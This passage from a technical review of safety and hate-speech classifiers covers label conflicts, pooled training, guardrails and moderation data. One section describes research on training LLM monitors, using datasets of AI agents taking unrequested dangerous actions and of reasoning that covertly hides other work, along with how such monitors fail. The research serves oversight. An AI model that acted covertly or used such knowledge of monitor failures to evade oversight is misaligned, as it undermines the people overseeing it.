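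Label disagreement may also limit results on the opening questions. Many of the 36 datasets use nearly the same broad question but apply different labeling rules, and HIPPO's prompts name the category without defining it. If two datasets both label whether a text is "hateful", the model can tell which rule applies only from the text's style or topic. This explanation is tentative, because pooling improved results on the opening questions of the other three datasets.

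The two classification losses may also be noise. The comparison has no confidence intervals, and with 2,000 test texts for EDOS-A and 1,153 for HASOC19-A, sampling error alone could be about as large as the losses. However, none of the four pooled models matched the separately trained model on either task, which is weak evidence that the losses are real.

The biggest gain was 9.1 points, on the follow-up questions of AMI18, a dataset about misogyny. The developers found that the separate model often confused two of its labels, "discredit" and "dominance". EDOS has labels with similar meanings, "derogation" and "animosity", and the pooled model confused each pair less often.

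Pooled training can beat separate training and still leave a model worse than it was with no hate-speech training. This happened on three of the 14 tasks where HIPPO showed a positive transfer gain. For example, on identifying whether a hateful post in HASOC19 has a specific target, the base model scored 63.4, compared with 52.3 after separate training and 52.8 after pooled training.

Versions of HIPPO trained without the target dataset scored 56.4 on average, down from 70.3 with it. This was still above the untrained base model's 50.4, but six tasks fell below the base model. In three of the six, the model must decide whether a text is targeted, a term the datasets define differently. About half the texts in HatEval19 are labelled targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. On HatEval19's follow-up questions, including its own training data raised the score from 29.3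 to 80.0. A few labels from the target dataset may be enough to correct this kind of error, but the number needed was not tested.

### Doing well everywhere and doing well on one policy

Pooling data might help only because it gives the model more examples. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) separated the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data. They collected 13 datasets of English tweets, converted the labels to "hate" or "not hate", and trained each language model in three ways: on one dataset, on a mixture of the same size, and on the full pool of 58,213 tweets. The table shows macro-F1 for the single dataset that gave each model its best average over 12 test sets.

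| Model | Single dataset | Own test set, alone | Own test set, full pool | Average, alone | Average, same-size mixture | Average, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | MHS | 89.3 | 87.7 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| TimeLMs | AYR | 87.7 | 87.2 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa | AYR | 86.3 | 87.0 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT | HTPO | 73.5 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |

The same-size mixture improved the average by 2.7 to 10.3 points, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Some of this gain may come from class balance, because the mixture had equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful tweets. Adding the rest of the data improved the average further.

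The columns for the model's own test set matter more to a team with one policy. The full pool includes the single dataset's training tweets, so the difference between those two columns is a transfer gain, which is negative for three of the four models. Two of the losses are small, but BERT lost 13 points on HTPO, a dataset about hate towards political opponents in the 2020 US election. Only 59 of the test tweets are hateful, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain.

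The HTPO training tweets made up less than 4% of the pool, so the borrowed data had about 27 times as much weight. Antypas and Camacho-Collados did not test whether a lower weight would have removed the loss, so the loss could be weak or strong negative transfer. The three other pooled models also did slightly or considerably worse on HTPO than models trained only on MHS or AYR, even though the pool contained HTPO's own training tweets.

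Pooling did correct some errors that came from collecting data by keyword. The tweets in HateX, another of the datasets, came from searches for hateful words. A model trained only on HateX labelled a friendly birthday message as sexist because it contained crude words, but the pooled model did not flag it.

### Borrowing first and adding target data later

A team can also train on the borrowed data first and then fine-tune on target data. Inan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They took Llama Guard, which they had already trained on Meta's own policy, and its base model, Llama2-7b, and fine-tuned both on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the ToxicChat training data. Llama Guard performed about as well with 20% of the data as Llama2-7b did with all of it, and it did better when both received the same amount.

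This result shows that examples labelled under a different policy can save a lot of annotation, but it doesn't show what happens when a model trains on both datasets at once. In sequential training, the target labels come last and can overwrite borrowed rules that don't fit. When the datasets are pooled, conflicting borrowed labels influence the model until training ends. Also, Llama2-7b gave malformed answers before fine-tuning, while Llama Guard had already learned the expected format, so some of Llama Guard's early advantage may come from the format rather than from what it had learned about harm.

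### Useful and harmful borrowed data in one system

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government uses, built to detect six kinds of harm in the mixture of languages that Singaporeans use online. OpenAI's embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which a small network classifies using one head per category. The team added a seventh head that predicts only "safe" or "unsafe" and trained all seven together. They report that this consistently improved overall F1, but they don't say by how much.

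The extra binary head learns from every kind of harm at once, so in this case a merged "unsafe" label was useful. The team used it alongside the category labels, and each category kept its own head. However, the binary head and the category heads give contradictory results on about 4% of texts. The team could avoid this by classifying a text as unsafe whenever any category head flags it, but they kept the binary head because it performed better.

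Borrowed English data was much less useful than local data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone and 81.5% for the two combined. The team chose a mixture of 85% local and 15% English data because it scored best across its benchmarks, so the 1.2-point gain from adding English data may be slightly overstated.

The team removed three public datasets, Aegis 2.0, Aya Red-teaming and HateXplain, which lowered F1 by as much as 30%. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had already relabelled the English data, so the original labels were probably not the main problem. The texts may have been too different from Singaporean ones for a small network to handle both well, or Gemini may have made labelling mistakes.

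Adding machine-translated training data did even more harm. A version trained only on Singlish, the local form of English, scored 50.9 on a Tamil test. When the team added Malay and Tamil translations of the same texts, the score fell to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations often lost the toxicity of the original, which would make the copied labels wrong.

### What "hate", "offensive" and "toxic" mean in different datasets

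"Hateful," "toxic" and "offensive" have no standard boundaries between them. *From Specialization to Generalization* defines hate speech as abusive language that targets specific groups, and toxic speech as vulgar or profane language that may be neither abusive nor hateful. "Offensive" often includes insults aimed at one person. Under these definitions, speech can be hateful but not toxic, such as a polite call to expel an ethnic group, or the reverse, such as a friend's swearing.

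Datasets also differ in which groups they count as targets of hate speech. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) compares the definitions behind six popular hate-speech datasets. Two definitions include socially dominant groups, such as men or white people, two exclude them, and two don't address the question. "White men are trash" is therefore hate speech under some of the definitions but not others.

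Annotators disagree even when they use the same definition. In *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled 2,030 memes separately for rude tone and for intolerant content, such as attacks on a group. The two experts agreed with each other on about 90% of memes, but with the third annotator, a trained non-expert, on only about 70%. Some of the apparent conflict between datasets is therefore ordinary annotator disagreement.

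A builder who merges the datasets has to decide what to do with the middle categories. The effect is easiest to see in a collection of about 25,000 tweets from 2017, usually called Davidson or AHSD:

- With the original labels, 6% of the tweets are hate speech, 77% are offensive but not hateful, and 17% are neither.
- Antypas and Camacho-Collados counted only hate speech as positive. In their version, 25% of 5,451 tweets are hateful, which suggests that they dropped most of the offensive ones.
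- Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, merged "offensive" into "hate", which made 83% of the tweets hateful.

A classifier trained on the last version would mostly learn to detect offensive language, which causes overflow if the target policy covers only hate speech. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the merger is a simplification and can inflate measured recall on datasets with broad definitions.

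A single "hateful" label loses the distinction between rude tone and intolerant content. The two usually occur together in Herrmann and colleagues' memes, but 13% of the memes were rude without being intolerant, and 6% were intolerant without being rude. Training on new labels for rudeness and intolerance together with the original "hateful" label improved overall performance. The original label helped because it supplemented the more specific labels instead of replacing them.

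Pooling can still help when labels are merged. Dang and colleagues trained BERT on hate-speech datasets in one language and then on 16 datasets in four languages. Average macro-F1 rose from 71.9 to 74.4 on German and from 75.0 to 76.9 on Spanish, while English, which had the most training data of its own, stayed at 86.6. Their test labels used the same merged definition as the training labels, so the scores would not show whether the model flagged merely offensive language as hate speech.

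These conflicts are hard to find by looking for duplicates. HIPPO's developers searched their whole collection for identical texts with contradictory labels in different datasets and found only 75 affected examples. They caution that conflicts between similar sentences are harder to identify.

### Label conflict in newer guardrail datasets

Guardrails, the safety classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, have the same problem across more categories. *SingGuard* (2026) maps the labels in public datasets to its own policy instead of merging the datasets directly, which "would introduce inconsistent supervision". It then has a language model check each label and relabels any example whose label the model rejects.

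In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three language models independently label 32,460 examples from nine guardrail datasets under the same 15 categories. The models agreed completely on 20,133 examples, and human annotators settled the other 12,327, or 38%. The 38% measures how hard the examples are to classify under one policy, not how often the original datasets contradict each other. More than a third of the unsafe examples belonged to several categories, so it is risky to assume that an example is safe under a category because it lacks that label.

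Mo and colleagues argue that training a single guardrail causes "task interference", because the model has to learn different decision boundaries for different threats. Their alternative, RouteGuard, uses one model to choose among five specialists. On test data from the same sources as the training data, it reached a macro-F1 of 70.99 across categories, compared with 70.54 for the best single model. Such a small gap is very weak evidence of interference. The gap was larger on two datasets that neither system had trained on, where RouteGuard scored about 31 and the best single model about 29. With pooled F1, which gives common categories more weight, the scores were 53 and 46.

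RouteGuard's advantage may come partly from having more parameters. With a small router and five specialists of the same size, it scored 67.8, while a single model of that size scored 62.7. A single model with 4 billion parameters, slightly more than all six small models combined, scored 69.9.

*Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports a much bigger loss on a different pair of tasks. Its developers trained a model to predict both the type of harm in a Chinese chat and its severity on a five-level scale. The joint model identified severity correctly 81.8% of the time, while a linear classifier using pretrained features from the same base model reached 91.7%. The test set had 9,000 examples, so chance can't explain a 10-point difference. The developers attribute the gap to the two tasks competing for the shared features, and suggest a separate encoder for severity or a small adapter that converts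 those features. But the two results come from different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from adding the harm-type labels.

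## Classifiers that read the policy in a prompt

Most of the classifiers described so far learned a rule from labels alone. A language model can instead receive the written policy in its prompt, together with the text to judge, and answer yes or no. In principle, one model could apply any written policy. But training it on a single policy can teach it to ignore the policy in the prompt.

### Training on one-token answers

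The prompt has three parts: the policy, the transcript, and an instruction to answer "1" if the transcript breaks the policy and "0" if it does not. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its builders can turn the answer into a score:

$$s = \frac{P(1)}{P(1) + P(0)}.$$

During fine-tuning, the builders compute the loss only on the answer token, so a transcript of several thousand words contributes one token of training signal.

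This format could remove the conflict in example A. With the policy $q$ in the prompt, the model can learn $P(y \mid x, q)$, a separate rate for each policy, instead of one pooled rate for the text $x$. A new policy would then need a new prompt instead of thousands of new labels. *SingGuard*, for example, lets operators use its full list of more than 80 risk types, a subset, or their own rules.

A classifier learns to use the policy in its prompt only if the correct training labels depend on it. If every training example carries the same policy, a model that judges the text alone can reach the same loss as one that reads the policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 general language models and five guardrails built to apply changing policies given in the prompt. It found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept.

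### Training on cyber harm, testing on AI agents

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, measured how much one classification task helps with another. They used five datasets, each with its own yes-or-no question:

| Dataset | Examples | Question | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Does the user want help with a cyber attack or similar abuse? | Training and testing |
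| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Does the user want help with chemical weapons? | Training |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | Did an AI agent do something dangerous that nobody requested? | Training and testing |
| IMDB | 25,000 | Is this film review positive? | Training |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 | Does the reasoning about a biology question hide work on a maths problem? | Testing |

The two harm datasets consist of synthetic conversations. For ControlArena, the researchers trained on transcripts from two environments and tested on two others.

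Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers. They chose the learning rate that worked best on the ControlArena test set when they trained on ControlArena itself.

Training on cyber harm alone recovered 75% of the improvement that training on ControlArena agent transcripts gave on the held-out agent transcripts. For example, with invented numbers, if ControlArena training raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.85. The learning rate favoured ControlArena training, so the 75% may be slightly too low. Training on chemical harm or film reviews transferred less well to this test.

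The 75% figure compares cyber training with no training, so it is not a transfer gain as defined earlier. Target-only training was still better. The result matters most to a team that has a new policy and no labels for it.

In a second experiment, which did test pooling, Martin and Roger kept the ControlArena examples fixed and added more and more cyber examples, each with the cyber policy in its prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving on both agent transcripts and covert reasoning when cyber examples outnumbered agent examples 14 to 1, whereas a much smaller imbalance flipped the label in example A.

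The separate prompts may explain the difference, but Martin and Roger did not train a version without them. Chats about hacking also look very different from transcripts of agents writing code, so the two policies rarely apply to the same text. The experiment shows that a large amount of borrowed data does not necessarily overwhelm the target data, but it does not test what happens when two policies require different labels for similar texts, as with the self-harm team's graphic violence data.

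Some of the benefit probably comes from learning the task format. Training on film reviews was surprisingly helpful for covert reasoning, and Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's poorly calibrated scores on that dataset.

The benefit also carried over to longer answers. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, and one-token training on cyber harm raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC in this mode from 0.84 to 0.94. When asked to summarise agent transcripts, the cyber-trained model described the agent's dangerous actions as suspicious more often than before training, though it mentioned them no more often. One-token training on agent transcripts worked about as well as a simple form of reinforcement learning on the same data, and one-token training followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

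### Overflow and sticking

Martin and Roger found two cases in which the cyber-trained model followed the pattern in its training data instead of the prompt.

The first is overflow, where a prompt that asked only about cyber attacks made the model more confident that requests about chemical harm and misinformation should be flagged. The training data make this mistake easy because they contain few if any serious harms that the policy allows. The permitted conversations cover subjects such as defending systems, studying attacks and authorised security testing. "Is this a cyber attack?" and "Is this harmful?" therefore have nearly the same answer throughout training. The wording of the cyber policy may also have contributed, because its first instruction is to block requests "seeking to harm systems or people", which also describes a request for a chemical weapon.

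The second is sticking, which means still applying the trained rule when the prompt states a different one. Martin and Roger showed the model cyber-harm conversations and asked it, "Is the user French?" The model could answer this before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it tended to say yes when the conversation was harmful.

Martin and Roger measured both failures with log-odds, $\ln\big(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no})\big)$. A value of 0 means the model gives both answers equal probability, 2 means the probability of yes is about 88%, and −2 means it is about 12%. Log-odds show a growing bias before the answer flips, but they do not show how many texts a monitor would wrongly flag. Martin and Roger do not give error rates for either failure.

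Ordinary test scores can easily miss overflow. A test set without related harms cannot reveal it, as with 1-vs-benign scoring, and adding a few related harms barely changes the average. Suppose a classifier ranks a cyber attack above a harmless text 99% of the time, but above a chemical-weapons request only half the time. If chemical requests make up 5% of the permitted test texts, its AUROC is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.97.$$

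That looks excellent, yet any threshold that catches most of the cyber attacks would probably flag most of the chemical requests as well.

Sticking is even harder to notice, because it appears only when someone changes the question but keeps the texts similar. Martin and Roger's other tests did not reveal it because the agent transcripts were so unlike the cyber conversations. Performance also stayed the same when they rephrased the policy and asked for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0", but a model that ignored the policy entirely would pass that check too. A standard test of instruction following did not reveal a problem either, as the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.854 before cyber training and 0.856 after.

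A team can find these failures only by testing texts whose correct label differs from the one the trained rule would give. The checks before deployment include building a test set of such texts.

### Instruction training after classifier training

Martin and Roger reduced both failures by following classifier training with general instruction training, in which a model practises answering many kinds of requests. This probably works because the right answer depends on the specific request.

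Mixing classification and instruction data worked poorly. The mix had 3,000 classification examples with one answer token each and 200,000 instruction examples with about 4,000 answer tokens each. The usual loss averages over all answer tokens in a batch, and only about one token in 270,000 came from classification, so the model learned much less about classification.

Training on all the classification examples first avoided this problem. Across the three model sizes, the final classifiers were about as good as those trained on classification alone. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 in a mixed run also helped.

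The remedy largely, but not completely, corrected overflow and sticking. It slightly lowered performance on the original classification task, and it requires training on about 800 million extra tokens. Martin and Roger had each Qwen3 model write its own answers to the instruction prompts so that this stage would not teach it a new style. A team that uses another model's answers may get different results.

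Martin and Roger studied only a few tasks and ran most of their experiments on one model family. On another model, GPT-OSS-20B, one-token training gave only small, inconsistent gains when the model reasoned before answering. Martin and Roger showed overflow and sticking after training on a single task, so we don't know how common either failure is after training on many policies.

The cyber classifier overflowed without any borrowed data, so overflow alone does not prove negative transfer. A team has to check whether pooled training makes overflow worse than target-only training does. Borrowed data might even reduce overflow if the team uses chemical-harm examples as negatives for the cyber policy.

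### Image guardrails under a changed policy

Research on image classifiers provides some of the missing error rates. For *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test from 62 pairs of images. In each pair, an image editor removed the harmful detail from one copy, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators labelled every image under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss.

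The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the others.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
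| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The collapse after training on L1 is weak evidence about policies, because every training label was "safe" and the model learned to repeat it. Training on L4 is more informative, since it raised the model's L4 score by 3 points and lowered its L5 score by 12.

Piao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that guardrails cannot generalise across policies. Training on L5 also improved the scores on L3 and L4, and the 7-point drop on L1 amounts to about eight images. Reinforcement learning caused smaller losses, but it also taught the model much less about L5.

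QwenGuard-7B, a ready-made guardrail, gave clearer evidence that a classifier can stick to the policy it was trained on. It scored 84.6 on the benchmark that goes with its training data, compared with 57.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no guardrail training. Averaged over the five policies, however, QwenGuard scored only 32.8, below both Qwen2.5-VL-7B (48.7) and the older Qwen2-VL-7B (36.7). It flagged 84% of the images even under the policy that allows everything. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street photo, it replied with a safety verdict. Piao and colleagues trained a better guardrail on the same data using reinforcement learning, but it averaged 45.6, still below Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

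*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether a model sticks to the same answer when the policy changes. Its benchmark pairs each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight prompts, and nearly every image is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers about the same image, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that never changes its answer scores 0, while random guessing between "safe" and "unsafe" would get both right a quarter of the time.

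| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The first three models had respectable F1 scores but almost never adapted to the policy. On the half of the benchmark with more familiar policies, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9 and an accuracy of 50.0%, close to the 66.7 and 50% that would come from flagging every image in a balanced test set. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, general models that are no longer the newest, adapted far more often. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B is the guardrail that Piao and colleagues built with reinforcement learning.

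In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper drop for the guardrail LLaVAGuard. Its accuracy was 0.688 on its own dataset and exactly zero on two others, which contain images of hanging and weapons. InternVL2.5-26B, a general model, scored 0.432 and 0.607 on those two. The zeros could partly reflect a mismatch in category names, and LLaVAGuard scored above 0.9 on two other outside datasets, which contain sexual images and cigarettes.

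Specialised training does not always cause this damage. Xu and colleagues trained a guardrail on six questions and answers per image, to help it keep following policies. They then gave it written definitions and text examples for eight new categories, including gambling and cults. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as general models, but the 2-billion-parameter version kept reverting to the categories it was trained on. Some of the new categories, such as guns and cocaine, overlap with the weapons and drugs category in the training data, so not all the harms tested were unfamiliar.

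### Giving the same content two different labels

If sticking happens because the policy never changes the right answer during training, builders can add examples in which it does. Song and colleagues trained on pairs with the same image and two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. Let $s^+$ be the model's "unsafe" score under the blocking policy and $s^-$ its score under the permissive one. They added the loss

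$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big),$$

which is positive until $s^+$ exceeds $s^-$ by a margin $m$. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score and always pays the full penalty.

Their ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, showed that the paired examples helped only when the model was also trained with this loss. The 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9 after ordinary training on varied policies. Adding the paired examples without the pair loss lowered it to 59.2, and adding them with the pair loss raised it to 76.9. For the smaller model, the three figures were 65.8, 56.1 and 66.7.

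Despite the overall gain, the pair stage lowered the larger model's Policy Shift Score on familiar policies from 83.1 to 73.8, while raising it on unfamiliar ones from 57.5 to 70.4. Song and colleagues repeated the evaluation but not the training, so the gain of 0.9 in the smaller model's F1 could easily be due to chance.

*Shieldstral* applies the same idea to text by changing the question. One training text encourages someone to set a building on fire while people sleep. The correct label is "yes" if the question is about physical violence and "no" if it is about a neighbouring category absent from the text, so the model must use the question to get both right. Most harms are absent from any given text, which would make "no" labels far more common, so the developers added copies of the positive examples with reworded questions to make the labels more balanced.

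No ablation isolates the effect of the "no" examples, but the developers did compare training with and without their generated data, which contain both "yes" and "no" examples. Adding the data raised recall sharply and lowered precision. The untrained model never flagged anything and was right 37.8% of the time, so 37.8% of the test examples were negatives, meaning texts from a neighbouring category. Given the published precision and recall, the false positive rate on these texts was about 8% without the generated data and about 50% with them. The data were meant to teach fine distinctions, but overflow was much greater with them, at least at the standard threshold of 0.5.

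The developers corrected most of this by merging models, or blending the parameters of several trained versions. The final mix gave 60% of the weight to the model trained with generated data, 30% to the one trained only on public data and 10% to a general instruction-following model. The false positive rate fell to about 12%, while recall dropped from 95.0% to 85.7%. Adding only the general model left precision unchanged at 75.9%, so most of the improvement probably came from the public-data model.

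A third approach uses harmless examples that keep the topic of harmful ones but change the intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained on about 1.23 million prompts built from a fixed policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary. Each subcategory also lists the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, these include fire investigation and forensic tests for accelerants. The developers also wrote everyday harmless prompts with wording close to that of commonly confused policies, instead of sampling harmless text at random.

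Each surface feature needs to appear in harmless examples as well as harmful ones. The developers at first translated only the harmful prompts, and the model learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today". They fixed this by translating harmless prompts too.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guardrail. This comparison tests the whole system, so it does not show how much the twins contributed. The developers also took style models and difficult examples from the training portions of several of these benchmarks, which may have given HaloGuard an advantage. *HaloGuard 1.0* addresses a narrower problem than *Shieldstral*. Its twins teach the model to pass harmless text that sounds dangerous, but not real harms that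 a particular policy allows, and the model does not take a new policy in its prompt.

### Shared representations of harm

Overflow would be easier to explain if language models represented different harms in similar ways. Researchers can investigate this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 harm categories on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared size of the 55 probe directions.

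A shared harm direction could explain why cyber data help with other harms and why a cyber classifier flags them. But the experiment was likely to find such a direction, because every probe had to separate harmful prompts from the same set of ordinary ones and none had to tell one harm from another. Each category also had only 10 harmful prompts. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data of the same kind, but the combined probes reached only 0.65 on other datasets. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes still classified the prompts accurately, so the activations contained other information about harm that the first probes did not use.

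Later work suggests that probes for harm partly respond to wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes outperformed a words-only method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

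## Pooled sources and production moderation systems

Companies that run moderation systems usually start with public datasets, add generated examples and texts from their own traffic, and retrain as new labels come in. Markov and colleagues' description of OpenAI's 2022 system is probably still the most detailed public account of this process. They advise using public data to build a noisy first model, but warn that the same data can make the model worse once a team has enough properly labelled examples of its own. The bias-variance tradeoff described earlier predicts the same pattern.

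### How OpenAI's training data grew

Harms such as self-harm were so rare in OpenAI's traffic that the company had little choice but to borrow training data. Markov and colleagues compared three training sets, each containing the one before it. The smallest had about 90,000 public examples, taken from academic datasets and web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The next added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the largest added 60,000 labelled texts from production traffic. The researchers trained each model three times and tested it on production texts. The table gives the average AUPRC with and without domain-adversarial training (explained below).

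| Category | Public | Public, adversarial | Plus synthetic | Plus synthetic, adversarial | Plus production | Plus production, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
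| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

Labels from production traffic made by far the biggest difference. Without adversarial training, they raised the mean score across the eight categories from 0.458 to 0.713, and the self-harm score from 0.086 to 0.621.

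The synthetic examples raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI had built them from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with a demographic group to make a hateful example and with an object, such as a black blanket, to make a safe one. Markov and colleagues don't explain why the same examples lowered the graphic violence score. Perhaps the templates, which were about hate, made graphic violence rarer in the training set. The drop could also be chance, because the validation set had about 5,500 texts, and if graphic violence was as common there as in random traffic (0.25%), only about 14 contained it. The researchers report averages over three runs but not how much the runs varied.

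All of these runs included the public data, so the table can't be used to measure transfer gain as defined earlier, and it doesn't support the warning that public data eventually hurt. That warning rests on OpenAI's experience. In the paper's closest thing to a test, OpenAI generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and labelled each according to the prompt that produced it. Adding them made the model worse, but the paper gives no scores. OpenAI also tuned its mixture of public and production data during the work, and the production texts are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

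A comparison with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, suggests that classifiers do better when their training data is labeled under the same policy as the test. OpenAI trained its model on half of Jigsaw's public training data, but Perspective still scored higher on Jigsaw's test for insults (0.881 against 0.855). On OpenAI's own labels for violence, OpenAI's model scored 0.737 and Perspective 0.520.

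### Domain-adversarial training

Much of the public data was short text from Twitter and Wikipedia, while production texts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the language model to imitate. Domain-adversarial training is meant to stop a classifier from relying on such differences. It adds a critic, a small network that turns the encoder's features for a text into a single number. The critic is trained to make the average number for public texts as different as possible from the average for production texts, while the encoder is trained to shrink that difference and still predict the harm labels. If the encoder succeeds, its features no longer show where a text came from, and a rule learned from public texts is more likely to work on production texts.

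Let $f_z$ be the encoder and $f_d$ the critic. The gap between the two sources is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{public}}\, f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{production}}\, f_d(f_z(x)) \,\Big|,$$

and training solves

$$\min_{\theta_z,\,\theta_c} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_c + \mu \max_{\theta_d} \mathcal{L}_d \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the usual classification loss, the $\theta$s are the parameters of the encoder, classifier and critic, and OpenAI set $\mu$ to 0.01. It also kept every critic parameter between −0.01 and 0.01, since otherwise the critic could widen the gap just by scaling up its output. The critic needs to know only the source of a text, so the production texts need no harm labels. OpenAI used 100,000 unlabelled ones.

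With public data alone, the method improved scores in all eight categories. Self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.281 and graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.453. Once the training set included production labels, the method still helped five categories, but it lowered the hate score from 0.843 to 0.818 and slightly lowered two others. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't find features that worked very well for both kinds of text.

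Another possible reason is that the sources contain different proportions of hateful text. Suppose 30% of the public texts are hateful but only 0.2% of the production texts are. A feature that detects hate perfectly would also help the critic tell the two sources apart, so training would push the encoder to weaken it. Weakening that feature may be acceptable if the model would otherwise learn a rule that fails on production traffic, but less so if it can learn directly from production labels.

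Adversarial training also changed the effect of the synthetic examples. They lowered the score for graphic violence without adversarial training but raised it from 0.453 to 0.507 with it. For threatening hate, they raised the score from 0.393 to 0.570 without adversarial training and lowered it from 0.643 to 0.577 with it. A loss from borrowed data may therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

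### Separate heads and separate models

OpenAI's eight separate output heads, each a small network with 256 hidden units, also needed fewer parameters than a single final network with eight outputs. Markov and colleagues report no scores showing how much interference the heads avoided.

Mo and colleagues do give scores for a more drastic separation, in which RouteGuard splits the categories among five specialist models. The table compares each specialist with a single model trained on all 15 categories, using macro-F1 within the specialist's group of categories, for models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

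| Group | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

Pooling hurt performance on agent safety, where the specialist led by more than 10 points at both sizes. This group covers actions such as deleting a user's emails without permission, which have little in common with hateful or violent text. The other differences were much smaller, and the larger single model beat the specialist on social risks. Based on these figures, a team might reasonably train a separate model for agent safety and pool most of the other data. However, three of the nine source datasets deal specifically with agents, so the specialist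 may have scored higher partly because it recognised their formats.

### How a symbol came to signal hate

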